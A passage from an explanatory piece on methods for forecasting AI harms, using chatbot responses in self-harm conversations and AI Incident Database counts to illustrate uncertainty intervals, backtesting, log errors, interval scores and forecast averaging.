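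| Change in share with a poor response | × 0.56 | 2 | × 0.28 to × 1.11 |

Mengesha and colleagues used the first factor; the other two are illustrative. If the errors are unrelated, multiplying random draws gives a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 9.6 million poor responses. Every forecast in the earlier table falls inside this interval, so the outcome might not be enough to tell which method was best.

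If the forecaster knew the growth in conversations exactly, the interval would shrink only slightly, to between 1.3 and 8.9 million. Each of the other two inputs contributes about three times as much to the variance as growth does. Measuring how chatbots other than ChatGPT respond would therefore be more useful than getting better user counts.

The change from 2025 is easier to forecast than the total. If the same method produces both years' estimates, an error in the starting level affects both and cancels out of the ratio. Poor responses are forecast to fall to 0.83 times their 2025 number, with an interval of 0.37 to 1.9. The chance that they fall at all is about two in three.

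Two data points are too few to show what shape a decline takes. A constant percentage decline fits the figures for 2024 and 2025 perfectly, but so does a single large improvement followed by none. In OpenAI's tests, the share fell in steps with each new version of the model. With only two points, the forecaster also can't measure how far results usually stray from the trend, so they have to use judgement to set the width of the interval.

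### Adding the recording probability

The self-harm forecast covers poor responses whether or not anyone reports them, so a forecast of database entries also depends on the share that gets recorded. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025. If harm falls to 0.83 times its 2025 level and the recorded share stays the same, we should expect about ten entries for 2026.

Incident recording has probably changed. Atherton reports that the database added incidents 1153 through 1253 from August to October 2025, or about 34 a month. From August to mid-November 2026, it added about 60 a month. If better recording explained the whole increase, the forecast would rise from ten entries to 18, and the count would go up even though harm had gone down.

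Some of the faster pace must reflect more harm, so 18 is too high if nothing else changes. But Atherton told TIME that the rise in incidents also partly reflects more media scrutiny of AI. Editors' searches can also raise the count. In the spring of 2026, Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and south-eastern Europe, and found fake medical advertisements from 2024 that the database had missed.

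A forecaster could therefore run the simulation with recording growth between 1 and 1.8 times. Entries also tend to be too vague for a simple multiplication. Of the 12 for 2025, three describe safety tests and three summarise several events or a general pattern, so only six are individual cases. Forecasting only individual cases would be better, even though chance would then have a larger effect.

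### Testing against simple rivals

To test a method, the forecaster makes a forecast using only the data available at some past date, then compares it with the outcome. Repeating this at successively later dates gives a rolling backtest. The split forecast should be compared with at least two simple alternatives: the latest count repeated with no change, and direct extrapolation from the same years. If it isn't more accurate than both, including the exposure data isn't justified.

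The model has to be built and tested on the data as they stood at the time. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database keeps updating its numbers for past years. The hackathon team's model forecast 120 incidents for 2023, 19% below the 149 in their data. But Stanford HAI's first published count for 2023 was 123, which would have made the forecast only about 2% too low. A forecaster working at the time would also have had lower counts for earlier years to learn from.

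The forecaster needs dated copies of the database, and has to choose whether to predict the first published count or the count after a year of late entries. Exposure data must also be limited to what was available on the forecast date. A backtest that forecasts 2025 harm from actual 2025 ChatGPT usage tests only the harm rate, because nobody had that usage figure at the start of the year.

Yearly AI data allow very few tests. Robotaxis are currently the best option for a full backtest because Waymo publishes miles driven and crash counts every quarter. For other harms, forecasters could make quarterly predictions for several categories at once, though one surge of news coverage may affect them all and make the results less independent than they look.

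### When two errors look like success

A forecast of the total can be right because its two factors are wrong in opposite directions, as happened with the forecast of Polish road deaths for 1994. Scoring them separately reveals this, and logarithms make the errors easy to add:

**log error (harms) = log error (exposure) + log error (harm rate)**

Suppose there turn out to be 30 million relevant conversations in 2026, and 11% get a poor response. That makes 3.3 million poor responses, exactly the number in the first split forecast.

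| | Forecast | Invented outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 18 million | 30 million | 40% too low |
| Share with a poor response | 18.5% | 11% | 68% too high |
| Poor responses | 3.3 million | 3.3 million | None |

The forecast understates how much people use chatbots in a crisis and makes each conversation look much more dangerous than it is, which could mislead a regulator. The total will also be wrong once the errors stop cancelling. If the forecaster corrected the exposure to 30 million and kept the harm rate, the forecast would rise to 5.6 million.

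Rerunning an old forecast with the true exposure shows how much of its error came from the harm rate, and rerunning it with the true harm rate shows how much came from exposure. If correcting one factor makes the predicted total less accurate, the original forecast was accurate partly by luck, because errors in the two factors had partly cancelled out.

Percentage errors can mislead here too. A forecast of half the true value has a 50% error, while a forecast of twice the true value has a 100% error, so averaging percentage errors favors methods that forecast low. Log errors are the same size in both cases, which suits a forecast made by multiplication.

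### Checking the interval

A 90% interval should contain the outcome about nine times in ten. The hackathon team adjusted the width of their intervals until all three test years fell inside, then reported full coverage. This is weak evidence of how the intervals will perform in future years, because the team used the same three years to set the width and to check it. Even without any adjustment, intervals that contain the outcome only half the time would contain all three outcomes one time in eight.

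The test is much better with 20 independent outcomes. Intervals that actually contain 70% of outcomes would contain 18 or more of the 20 only about 4% of the time. With yearly totals, collecting 20 outcomes would take two decades.

Coverage alone also rewards intervals too wide to be useful. The interval score, which statisticians use to balance the two, adds a penalty for missing to the width of the interval. For a 90% interval:

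**score = width + 20 × distance by which the outcome falls outside**

Lower scores are better. The 2025 count was 362, so a hypothetical interval of 250 to 350 would score 340, which is its width of 100 plus 20 times its miss of 12. A hypothetical interval of 200 to 450 would score better, at 250, despite being much wider, because it contains the count. An interval of 0 to 1,000 would also contain the count but would score 1,000.

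### Averaging the direct and split forecasts

The forecaster can also average the two methods' results. On a log scale, the direct forecast of 6.7 million poor responses and the split forecast of 3.3 million average to 4.7 million. If the outcome were 5 million, the direct forecast would be 33% too high and the split forecast 33% too low, while the average would be 6% too low.

Averaging helps most when the outcome lies between the two forecasts. If the outcome were 1.5 million, the average would be further off than the split forecast but closer than direct extrapolation. On a log scale, the average is never further off than the worse forecast, which is useful when nobody knows which of the two is worse.

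Equal weights are a sensible default because, with only a few years of AI data, estimated weights would mostly reflect chance. A longer backtest could show that one method deserves more weight. Unequal weights also make sense when the forecaster has specific evidence that one method will fail. For example, if a safety update has already cut harm per use, direct extrapolation would miss that reduction, and giving it half the weight would include only half of the reduction in the forecast.
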